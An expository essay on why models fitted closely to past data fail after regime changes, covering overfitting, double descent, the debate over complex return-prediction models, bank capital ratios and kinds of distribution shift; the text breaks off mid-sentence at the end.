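# Why models fitted closely to the past fail when the system changes, and why the failures are hard to diagnose

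## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Statistical models estimate an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation or the chance that a borrower will default, from patterns in past records. Banks, governments and hospitals rely on them. These models can be very accurate for years and still fail when the system they describe changes, as models of American mortgage losses did in 2007. A common explanation is that the model had learned the associations of one period without the causes behind them, and that its many parameters made the fault hard to find. This explanation combines several claims, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

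### A gearbox with an untouched switch

John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) describes a closed box with a crank on one side that turns a wheel on the other. In a contest to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, the organisers collect hundreds of thousands of measurements, give contestants 70% of them and withhold the rest. Hundreds of teams enter, and several of the best combine their entries into a large composite model that predicts the rotation very precisely. But the box may also have a switch that disconnects the gears, which nobody has ever used. When someone uses it, the wheel stops, but the composite model still predicts that it will turn.

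A model, in this setting, is a rule that turns inputs (the crank's rotation) into a prediction of an output (the wheel's rotation). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the rule. Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong* gives as examples the resistance in an electrical circuit and the spring constant, which fixes how far a spring stretches under a load. The simplest model of the gearbox has a single parameter, r:

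w = r × c

Here c is the number of turns of the crank and w is the number of turns of the wheel. Fitting means adjusting the parameters until the predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. The records used for fitting are the training data. If the first gear has 20 teeth and the last has 40, fitting will give r = 0.5.

Prediction error is the gap between prediction and outcome. Modellers usually square it and average it over many cases. A low error on the training data proves little, because a flexible enough model could store every recorded pair. Modellers therefore test the model on held-out data, which they keep back from fitting, like the 30% in the bunker. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes testing as judging a model on newly generated data "from the very same process". A good test score is therefore evidence about what will happen if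 that process continues.

A regime is a stretch of time in which the process that generates the data stays the same, and a regime change is a change in that process. Every measurement of the gearbox, in the bunker or out of it, came from one regime, with the switch untouched. Economic data seldom stay in one regime that long. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) links dramatic breaks in many economic series to recessions, financial panics and currency crises. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* (Ang and Timmermann, 2012) reports that average returns, their volatility and the relationships between assets often differ from one regime to the next.

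An association is a regularity in the data by which knowing one variable helps to predict another. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes, and a system's causal structure is the full set of its mechanisms. The gears are a mechanism, while the table of crank and wheel readings records only an association.

### The six premises

With these terms the explanation comes apart into six premises.

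1. A model chosen only for its fit reproduces the associations of its training period.

Fitting uses any association that lowers the error, whether the input is a cause of the output, an effect of it, or neither. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) proves a version of this for an artificial world in which a computer sets each variable from its direct causes and then, with a fixed probability, flips its sign. Variables further down the chain depend on the flipped value, so they provide evidence of whether a flip occurred. The best predictor that uses those effects has a lower training error than the best predictor that ignores them, but a higher error against the value that the causes alone would have given.

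Suppose the value before any flip is 1, a flip changes it to −1 one time in ten, and the effects reveal every flip. The predictor that uses the effects then has a training error of 0 and an average squared error of 0.4 against the unflipped value. The predictor that ignores them settles on 0.8, which gives a training error of 0.36 and an error of 0.04 against the unflipped value. Choosing by training error would therefore select the first predictor, even though its error against the unflipped value is ten times as large.

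But few modellers choose by fit alone. Many methods also favour simple rules, and Arpit shows that the causal predictor is the simplest function that meets a modified training objective. Sometimes the association and the causal relation also coincide. For example, turning the crank does turn the wheel, as the model w = 0.5 × c predicts.

2. Many causal structures produce those same associations, so fit does not pick out the right one.

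Wentworth draws two boxes, one with three gears and one with five, that behave identically from outside. In a plain row of meshed gears, the ratio depends only on the first and last gears, and with any odd number of gears both ends turn the same way, so data on the crank at one end and the wheel at the other cannot tell the boxes apart. The same problem arises with any two correlated variables, X and Y. Whatever their joint distribution (the probability of each pair of values), one can write a model in which X produces Y and another in which Y produces X. As Beretta (2026) points out in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, more data will not show which model is correct. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observation alone does not settle the effects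 of interventions, meaning outside changes to one mechanism that leave the others alone.

Observation rules out some structures. If the wheel's motion depends on the crank's present rotation and not on its earlier rotation, the box probably contains no flywheel. Background knowledge can rule out more. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. In 1979 Jaynes combined Wolf's counts with a guess about how manufacturers cut dice, and inferred that one die was slightly short along the axis joining its 3 and 4 faces. It is also unclear how much harm a wrong choice of structure does. Someone who believes the box has five gears when it has three will keep predicting just as well until a change occurs that would affect a five-gear box and a three-gear box differently.

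3. A regime change alters a mechanism or moves the system into states not seen before, and the associations change.

Throwing the switch changes a mechanism. In Wentworth's other case, someone attaches a motor to the crank. The gears stay the same, but the crank turns faster than any human arm ever turned it, so the inputs lie far outside the training data. Social systems can also change because people respond to policies. In *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models*, Raman, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn that relationships learned under one policy may fail under another once the participants adapt, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

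Whether the associations must change is less clear. With the motor running, the wheel still makes half a turn for each turn of the crank, unless something slips or breaks, and the one-parameter model stays accurate in a range that nobody had tested. A regime change also does little to explain a model's failure if the failure is the only evidence for the change, because the reasoning is then circular. Raman and colleagues note that methods for detecting drift in data do not establish whether a change is noise, a temporary regime or something lasting. The moment of change may also become visible only afterwards.

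4. Predictions then fail, and past accuracy gave no warning.

None of the measurements in the bunker were taken with the switch thrown, so a model could fit them all perfectly and still fail completely the next day. The Oxford Martin School's *Economic models and the financial crisis* describes a similar problem in economic forecasting. The forecasters' models assumed that there would be no unanticipated location shifts (sudden changes in the average level of a variable). Such models work while the economy's structure is stable but fail when a financial crisis begins.

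Experiments in machine learning complicate the second half of the premise. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. Accuracy on data like the training data correlated strongly with accuracy out-of-distribution, meaning on data drawn from a different probability distribution. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reports that models tend to keep their ranking from one dataset to another, but not their accuracy figures. A bank choosing between two models might therefore learn from their records which is likely to do better after a change, even if it could not learn how large the losses would be.

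Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse when the data change. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test collections and found subsets where this happened, sometimes containing more than half of the collection.

Another measurement may also have indicated a risk of failure when past accuracy did not. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, examined eight prediction tasks, four of which failed. The model's measured dependence on its single most important input averaged about 50% in the tasks that failed and 30% in those that held up. Eight tasks are too few to be strong evidence, and one task with a high figure held up because its main input had stayed stable.

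5. The parameters do not correspond to separate mechanisms, so the failure does not show what to repair.

No number in the contest's composite represents a gear or the switch, so when its predictions go wrong, its owners can see little more than that the error has risen. Wentworth's companion essay, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, contrasts such models with ones that researchers build from a system's parts and whose "internal parameters have physical meaning". When a model of the second kind fails, the failure gives researchers a clue about which part of the system they misunderstood.

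A parameter with a physical meaning can still have an unreliable value. According to Scientific American, when modellers cannot measure a parameter directly, they typically adjust it until the model reproduces historical data, which is also fitting. The gear ratio r has a clear physical meaning, but if modellers refit it after someone has thrown the switch, it drops to 0, and that value does not show which gears disengaged.

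Some diagnosis is possible without looking at the parameters. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the error on held-out data from the training source with the error on the new data. This separates the loss due to the shift from the loss due to overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the sample. An owner who can collect fresh data quickly may not need a diagnosis, since refitting might be enough. Wentworth grants that methods that ignore a system's internals are usually cheaper and faster, though their users must rebuild the models when conditions change.

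6. More parameters make both problems worse.

The two problems are the failure itself and the difficulty of diagnosing it. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) directly supports the premise about failure, arguing that extra capacity amplifies noise where rules change over time. In one test, models predicted deaths in intensive care using hospital records from 2008 to 2019. The score is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network fell from 0.954 on its training period to 0.760 on later records, while a much simpler model with inputs chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739. The pattern was similar for consumer loans under economic change, where the most complex model lost 0.039, an intermediate one lost 0.020, and a simple one with eight inputs gained 0.020.

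Lukas counts the hospital result in favour of the simple model because the criterion is stability. The neural network still had the higher final score, 0.760 to 0.739, and a hospital might reasonably prefer it. Overfitting may also have caused part of the drop in its score, and that part would have appeared with new patients even if nothing in the hospital had changed.

The number of parameters may be the wrong thing to count. A model with a billion parameters can be simple in effect if its structure prevents it from using most of its capacity, as Lukas accepts, and on that view robustness comes from the right constraints. Arpit finds that ordinary training fails out-of-distribution whatever the scale of the model or the data, which is a weaker claim than that scale does harm. The gearbox doesn't support that stronger claim either. With the switch thrown, the one-parameter model still predicts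 five turns of the wheel for ten turns of the crank, but the wheel doesn't turn, so the smallest possible model is as wrong as the composite.

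## Overfitting: fitting noise, fitting one period, and the number of parameters

Statisticians call a model overfitted when its fit to chance patterns in the sample raises its error on new data from the same source. People often use the word more loosely, for any model that fails in use. If a model predicted new data well for years before a crisis, overfitting in the statistical sense is unlikely to explain why it failed when the crisis came.

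### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that an output Y equals f(x) plus noise, where f(x) is the true average output when the input is x, and the noise has an average of 0 and a variance of σ². A modeller collects a training sample, fits a rule f̂ to it and uses the rule to predict a new case. Averaged over every sample the modeller might have collected, and over the noise in the new case, the squared error splits exactly into three parts:

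E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

E stands for an average. The noise, σ², is error that no rule can remove. The squared bias, (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))², is large when the rule is too rigid to match the true function f, whichever sample it is fitted to. The variance, Var(f̂(x)), measures how much the fitted rule changes from one sample to the next.

In this example, f(x) = x², the noise has a variance of 1, and each training sample has five points, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the expected squared errors of five polynomials fitted to such samples, averaged over the five inputs. New data have the same inputs but fresh noise. In the last column, every output has also risen by 3 since the fitting.

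| Polynomial | Coefficients | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Error on new data | Error after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Line | 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

The training error falls to 0 for the quartic, because a quartic has five coefficients and can pass through any five points. The error on new data is lowest for the quadratic, which has the right form. It then rises by 0.2 with each extra coefficient, from 1.6 for the quadratic to 2.0 for the quartic, which is overfitted. The gap grows quickly outside the range of the data. At x = 3, one step beyond the last training point, the quadratic's prediction has a variance of 4.6 and the quartic's has a variance of 251, because the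 quartic's prediction there is a sum of the five noisy outputs multiplied by positive and negative weights as large as 10.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

A modeller can also overfit with very rigid models by trying many and keeping the best. David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu studied this problem in backtests, which simulate a trading strategy on past prices. Investors usually judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

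A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but its annual Sharpe ratio measured over a single year will vary by luck, roughly as a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone tests 10 independent worthless strategies, the best will on average show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5. With 1,000 strategies, the expected best is about 3.2, which would look like extraordinary skill to an investor who saw only the best one.

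Longer records help because the luck in a measured Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years. With 1,000 worthless strategies, it takes about ten and a half years of data to bring the expected best Sharpe ratio down to 1. *Is it a great Autonomous Trading Strategy or you are just fooling yourself* (Bernardini and de Castro, 2021) restates a theorem from Bailey's group that gives an upper bound on the required length, 2 × ln(N) / S², where N is the number of strategies and S is the winner's Sharpe ratio. For the 1,000 strategies above, the bound is 13.8 years.

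Bailey's group also proposed a way to measure the problem, described in the Risk.net article *Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk*. The researcher divides the history into paired subsets, picks the best strategy on one subset, checks its rank on the other, then swaps the two and repeats the process with other pairs. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of trials in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the data not used to choose it. A high probability means that the selection method is unreliable, though some strategies in the pool may still be good.

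If each of the 1,000 strategies had a single parameter, the winning strategy's parameter count would not show how much freedom the search had to fit noise.

### Noise or regime

Bernardini and de Castro also call a model overfitted if its training data come from before a structural break (a regime change). Many practitioners use the word this way. This usage combines two faults with different causes and remedies.

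The last column of the table shows the effect of a location shift, here a rise of 3 in every output. The shift adds 9 to the squared error of every polynomial, from the constant to the quartic. The quadratic had the right form, no bias and the lowest error of the five, but its error still rose from 1.6 to 10.6. Eliminating the quartic's overfitting would have reduced its error after the shift only from 11.0 to 10.6.

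The two faults also appear at different times. An overfitted model does badly on new data from the start, even if nothing has changed. If a lender had overfitted a default model to loans from 2001 to 2003, the excess errors would have started with the next loans of the same kind. A model that predicted well from 2004 to 2006 but failed in 2007 relied on associations that were real in those years and did not hold afterwards. It had fitted one regime, which is not overfitting in the textbook sense.

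A long record of good predictions can also result from selection. If 1,000 forecasters each have an even chance of beating a benchmark every year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. A bank that hires one of the 31 because of that record has overfitted through its choice of forecaster. Years of good predictions are evidence against overfitting only if the model wasn't chosen because of them.

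Cross-validation, the standard check, detects overfitting but not dependence on a regime. The modeller splits the data into, for example, ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Accidents in the nine parts will not recur in the tenth, so an overfitted model does badly. An association peculiar to the period is present in all ten parts, so a model that relies on it does well on every test. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a theorem for one family of regressions in which the cross-validated error converges on the true prediction error as the sample grows. They define that error for a new case drawn independently from the training distribution, so the theorem no longer applies when the distribution changes. Testing the model on later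 years than those used to fit it is a stricter check, but only if the record includes a break.

Fitting noise and fitting one period can be hard to tell apart. The Risk.net article reports a study by Christian Fieberg, Thorsten Poddig and Eduard Baitinger of 90 models that forecast major market indexes. They fitted each model to 150 months of data and tested it on the periods before and after. Relative performance tended to persist, except among the very best performers. Baitinger's preferred explanation is that investors adopt the most profitable models and their trading removes the advantage, so a model's success changes the regime. Selecting lucky models would produce much the same pattern, and Baitinger accepts that it may contribute. The test on earlier data could help separate the two explanations, because a lucky model should perform worse both before and after its training period,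 while a model that investors had crowded into should perform worse only afterwards.

### A Ponzi scheme's flawless record

The operator of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors out of later investors' deposits and calls the payments profits. Suppose a scheme credits its clients with 10% a year, owes them $100 million, and holds $20 million in cash. In an ordinary year, clients withdraw $10 million and new clients deposit $12 million, so everyone who asks for money gets it. But if a recession comes instead, and existing clients ask for $40 million while new clients deposit only $2 million, the scheme has just $22 million to pay them and collapses.

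Up to that point, the record shows a return of 10% every year, which clients could withdraw in cash. A model with one parameter, "next year's return will be 10%", has zero error on the training data and on any year held back as a test, so each further year of data makes the investor more confident. The model fits no noise and has no unnecessary parameters, so it is not overfitted by any definition.

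Insisting on a record that spans different conditions may not prevent overfitting to one period. Bernard Madoff kept a scheme going for well over a decade, through rising and falling markets, until the crisis of 2008. An investor could fairly have said that the record covered several regimes of the stock market. But the payments depended on whether deposits kept up with withdrawals, and in that respect the whole record came from one regime. Which periods count as the same regime depends on the mechanism that produces the output, and someone who sees only the returns does not know that mechanism. Asking which investments had earned the money would have been more useful than another ten years of returns.

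Studying earlier frauds helps less than one might hope, since the next operator can study them too and avoid the known warning signs.

### More parameters than observations

Each extra coefficient in the polynomial table adds 0.2 to the variance, but the table ends at five coefficients for five observations, and the pattern changes beyond that point. Within the table's range, the results seem to support the premise that more parameters make failure worse.

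When there are more parameters than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, known as the ridgeless solution. *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides by Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025), explains how the predictions change as parameters are added. They swing wildly as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, where only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly. Each parameter added beyond that point allows more exact fits, so the smallest sum of squared coefficients shrinks. The predictions become steadier, and the error on new data falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues documented this second fall in 2019, and researchers call the whole pattern double descent.

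In an extreme case, the training data is a single observation in which every input equals 1 and the output is 1. A model with one input must set its coefficient to 1 to fit it, but a model with 100 inputs can fit it by setting each coefficient to 0.01. If the inputs in a new case are +1 or −1 at random, the small model predicts 1 or −1. In the large model the contributions mostly cancel, so its prediction has a typical size of 0.1. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the large model's smaller predictions in such new cases are much safer if the original observation was due to chance.

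The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of effective complexity, or how flexible a fitted model is in practice. Guo and colleagues use a better measure, the effective degrees of freedom, which captures how strongly the fitted values respond to the observed outputs. They apply it to ridge regression, which adds to the squared error a penalty of z times the sum of squared coefficients. Each independent direction of variation in the inputs then counts as d² / (d² + z) of a parameter, where d² is the amount of variation in that direction. If d² is 1, the direction counts as one parameter when z = 0, half a parameter when z = 1 and a tenth when z = 9. In their example, a model with 15 predictors and no penalty has 16 effective degrees of freedom, while a model with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of a billion has about 1, which comes from its intercept.

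Counting parameters can overstate the complexity of a neural network, because many settings of its weights can produce the same behaviour. In the rule y = a × b × x, for instance, only the product of a and b affects the output, so the two parameters act as one. The post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* instead recommends the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one tightens the definition of "nearly". The parameter count sets only an upper limit on this coefficient. The post also warns that present methods of estimating it are unreliable and sometimes return impossible negative values.

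Double descent does not make large models safe. When error falls the second time, it may never get as low as a good small model's. Lukas adds that double descent concerns new data from a fixed distribution, and that its benefits do not carry over when the distribution shifts. The first claim is true by definition, but the second is an empirical question, and the results of experiments on large neural networks are more mixed.

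### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months

Financial economists have debated how many parameters a model should have when predicting next month's return on the American stock market. Returns are extremely noisy, and most known predictors have little success on new data. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

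They used monthly returns from 1926 to 2020 and 15 conventional predictors, including inflation, interest rates, the ratio of dividends to prices and the previous month's return. To increase the number of parameters without adding new information, they generated random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave function, such as a sine, of a random weighted sum of the 15 predictors. A regression then fits one coefficient to each feature. The largest model had 12,000 features and was trained on 12 months of data, which gives 1,000 parameters per observation. Each month the simulated investor held an amount of the market proportional to the forecast, then refitted the model on the latest 12 months.

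Kelly and colleagues' theorem concerns the limit in which the numbers of parameters and observations both grow while their ratio stays fixed. A higher ratio of parameters to observations raises the strategy's expected return, because more features approximate the unknown relation more closely. Volatility explodes when the ratio is near 1 and then falls, as in double descent. With appropriate shrinkage of the coefficients, the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity throughout. Jaewon Yang's lecture slides, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), point out that this rise depends on the features capturing only part of the true signal, with each addition capturing more of it. If the model already contains the whole signal, the Sharpe ratio falls as complexity increases. Kelly and colleagues think this does little to support small models, since no model is ever correctly specified. They also say that the result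 doesn't justify adding arbitrary predictors.

The data seemed to agree with the theory. In the slides by Kelly and colleagues, the largest models earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. The part of their return that holding the market doesn't explain has a t-statistic of 2.9, where values above about 2 are conventionally significant. An earlier version of the talk, by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou and also called *The Virtue of Complexity*, adds that the strategy cut its holdings almost to zero before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. But *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same protocol, stops at 50 parameters per observation because the benefits of adding features vanish in practice beyond that.

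Learning so much from 12 months of data would overturn most of what economists believe about these predictors, which move slowly and seem to need decades of observation. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers that challenged the findings. In the most thorough reply, *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) asked what the 12,000 coefficients were doing.

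The answer starts from algebra. When parameters outnumber observations, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window, and the weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble the current ones. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months comes very close to

exp(−2 × D)

where D is the squared distance between the two months' values of the 15 predictors. Months at a squared distance of 0.1 have a similarity of 0.82, and months at a squared distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.14. (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also rescaled their features, which shifts the weights, and Nagel shows that a simple adjustment reproduces their forecasts with a correlation of 0.93.)

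Since the predictors move slowly, the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast therefore puts most weight on recent returns, which amounts to a momentum strategy of buying after the market has gone up. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow and the weights shrink, so the strategy also pulls back in turbulent periods. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum. On this account, the retreat before recessions was a mechanical response to volatile predictors and required no foresight.

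Nagel wrote down a rule that does the same thing without a regression. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule's information ratio, which measures return beyond the market's per unit of the extra risk, was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the model with 12,000 features. After Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns, the large model's unexplained return fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9.

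Nagel tested whether the large model had discovered the momentum rule in the data by adding an artificial component to the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A method that learned from its training data should have changed direction, or at least stopped betting. The large model kept buying after gains and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.193, although the loss fell just short of conventional significance. In another test, Nagel kept the real returns and randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in each predictor. This destroyed much of the information about future returns but preserved how slowly the predictors moved and when they were volatile. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

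Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, maintain that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original findings. Yang summarises their answers to three of the critics. They reply to Nagel that the simple rule is a distillation of the complex model, and that nobody should expect a model to find a pattern after someone has altered only the returns. They also say that the forecasting power disappears when they substitute fake predictors that move just as slowly but are unrelated to returns. Nagel answers that the fake predictors had constant volatility, so they removed the volatility timing along with the information. Nagel's own test kept the volatility timing, and the performance survived. The reply about altered returns is also weak, because last month's return was among the 15 predictors and because the model bet against the new pattern rather than just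 missing it.

Other critics attacked the measurements, and Kelly and Malamud have better answers to them. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts before computing performance and found that the advantage of complexity disappeared. Kelly and Malamud respond that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. This is a fair point, and another example of how little one can learn about a model from its parameter count. Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yichi Shi showed that measurement error in the predictors can reverse the benefit of complexity. Kelly and Malamud call this a special case of their theory and add that enough noise will ruin any model. Hasan Fallahgoul used information theory to derive limits under which complex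 relations cannot be learned from samples as small as 12 months.

Buncic also criticised the absence of an intercept, the constant term that lets a regression forecast the average return when the predictors are uninformative. Kelly and Malamud say they left it out to keep the model from picking up the momentum effect. Guo and colleagues found that this did not work, because the random features do not average to zero and their coefficients can therefore reproduce an intercept. Once Guo and colleagues centred the features, the forecasting power vanished and only the historical average remained. With a 12-month window, that average is the mean of the past year's returns, which is a crude momentum signal. Their account therefore largely agrees with Nagel's.

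Guo and colleagues also found double descent in the market data. With training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, the error of the ridgeless model spiked when the number of parameters equalled the number of observations and then declined, but it never fell below the error of the historical average. They prove that the same curve appears even when the predictors contain no information, in which case the best penalty is infinite and the ideal ridge model reduces to the average. A falling error curve is therefore not evidence that a large model has found a signal. Their theory assumes independent observations, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for market data.

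Returns may still be predictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on true predictability, on the reasoning that a model trained on limited data will recover only some of it. Nagel called the apparent virtue of complexity "an illusion" in a June 2025 draft, but accepted in the August version that models with many predictors may well beat artificially sparse ones, given suitable shrinkage and enough data. Models that compare thousands of individual stocks over 360 months seem to find real patterns. For such models, *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compared a method that keeps every factor with one that selects a few from the same pool. The selective method had the higher Sharpe ratio only when the pool was very large, which suggests that having many factors to choose from helps more than keeping them all.

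Contrary to the traditional warning, the model with 12,000 parameters did not fail through overfitting. But it also seems to have learned very little, so the episode does not clearly support or contradict the premise about parameters. The model behaved like a fixed rule with 12 declining weights, and nearly all of that rule's gains came before the 1970s. Although the model was refitted every month on the latest data, it kept applying the same rule after the gains had stopped.

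### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

Bank regulators faced a similar choice between simple and complex measures, and the crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested both. A bank's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio, which the international Basel rules rely on, first multiplies each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk. Regulators set some of the weights, and large banks estimate others with their own models.

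The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio can rank banks in opposite orders. Suppose bank A has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, of which $60 billion are mortgage securities with a weight of 20% and $40 billion are company loans with a weight of 100%. Its leverage ratio is 4%, but its weighted assets are only $52 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 7.7%. Bank B has $6 billion of capital and $100 billion of company loans, so both its ratios are 6%. The risk-weighted ratio makes A look safer. If the mortgage securities then lose 7% of their value, A loses $4.2 billion and is insolvent.

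In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared the leverage ratio with the risk-weighted ratio across about 100 of the world's largest banks, using figures from before the 2008 financial crisis. Only the leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor of which banks would fail. They argued that complex rules fit past risks too closely and that simple ones hold up better when the future is uncertain.

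Later work supports part of this. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche reported in 2013 that better-capitalised banks had higher share returns during the crisis, and that the link was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-adjusted ratio. Before the crisis, capital had made little difference to share returns, so a model fitted to those years would probably have given little weight to either measure. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), by David Aikman and colleagues, again found that simple indicators often beat complex ones at predicting which banks failed, and that short decision trees did about as well as regressions that used more information. Several of them also worked at the Bank of England and they studied the same crisis, so their paper is hardly an independent replication.

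Another Bank of England study, by Marcus Buckmann and colleagues in 2021, complicates the case for relying on one simple number. Among rules that would have flagged a high proportion of the banks that later failed, a combination of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding raised fewer false alarms than any of the three alone. The risk weights must therefore have contained some useful information, even though they performed poorly by themselves.

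The poor performance of risk-weighted measures should also not be attributed to their number of parameters. The 20% weight in the example is a single number, but it could accurately summarise decades of low losses and still be far too low once house prices fall nationwide, because it was fitted to one regime. Banks also had a reason to hold more assets with low weights, because these required less capital and many banks faced no binding limit on their leverage ratio before the crisis. The risk-weighted measure may have become less useful because banks were managing their balance sheets to satisfy it.

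## Regime change: what can change, and what past data can say about it

How badly a model fails after a regime change depends on what has changed. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, their joint distribution is a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

If 30% of a lender's borrowers are self-employed and 10% of self-employed borrowers default, then 3% of all borrowers are self-employed and default. Either the share of borrowers who are self-employed or their default rate can change.

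### Four kinds of change

Sometimes only the inputs change, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. Suppose a lender's average loss on a loan, in percent, is the square of the borrower's ratio of debt to income, and the ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 2. The best straight line through these losses is 2x − 0.67, with an average squared error of 0.09. If an advertising campaign then attracts borrowers with ratios close to 2, the squared error on their loans is about 0.44, although borrowers with any given ratio are no riskier than before. A lender that had fitted the square would have lost no accuracy. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that covariate shift matters little if a model's estimate of the distribution of outcomes for given inputs is very accurate, but that most models are local approximations that suit one range of inputs.

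The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, which researchers call concept drift. For most of the two decades before 2022, American government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so investors held bonds to offset losses on shares. The correlation between the two changed sign as inflation returned in 2022. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) gives this change as an example of a break in the process behind the data. A model fitted to the earlier data to predict bond returns from share returns would then have had the wrong sign.

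In a third case, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Bank failures, for example, come in waves. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, calculate that 19% of the American national banks operating between 1863 and 1934 failed, compared with 13% of commercial banks between 1935 and 2023. Suppose a warning sign appears at 80% of banks that are about to fail and 10% of sound banks. In a year when 1% of banks fail, a bank with the sign has a 7% chance of failing. In a year when 5% fail, its chance is 30%. A model fitted to years like the first would badly understate the risk in the second. But a supervisor who only wants to limit false alarms to 10% of sound banks can use the same rule in both years.

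Finally, inputs can take values that never occurred in the training data. On 20 April 2020, the price of American crude oil for delivery in May closed at about −$37 a barrel. Standard formulas for pricing oil options take the logarithm of the price, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so the formulas gave no answer. Most models will give an answer for an unfamiliar input, which can be worse than giving none.

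### What economists call them

Economists' terms do not match these four kinds one for one. A structural break usually means a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and so a form of concept drift. Malo, Viitasaari and colleagues (2018), in *Non-parametric Structural Change Detection in Multivariate Systems*, distinguish it from a change in the distribution of a series, such as a jump in its average. In their example two inputs with the same distribution exchange coefficients. If the inputs A and B are independent and the outcome changes from 2A + B to A + 2B, all three series keep the same average and spread, and someone who watches them separately will notice nothing. (They write that the joint distribution need not change either, which is a slip, since the covariance between A and the outcome halves.)

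A location shift, which the econometrician David Hendry considers the main cause of serious forecast failure, can occur in either factor. In the polynomial example, every output rose by 3, so the relation between input and outcome changed. If the average of an input jumps but the relation holds, the location shift is a covariate shift.

In James Hamilton's 1989 Markov-switching model, an economy moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities. Suppose it has a 1% chance of entering a crisis on any calm day and a 4% chance of leaving on any crisis day. Calm periods then last 100 days on average and crises 25, so crises take up 20% of days in the long run. Because the probabilities are fixed, one stretch of years differs from another only in the share of days spent in each state.

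### The share of crisis in the record

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, uses Hamilton's model with two states, calm and crisis, to work out how much a change in their shares costs. Poudel is an independent researcher, and the central result is an identity that follows from the definitions in a few lines of algebra:

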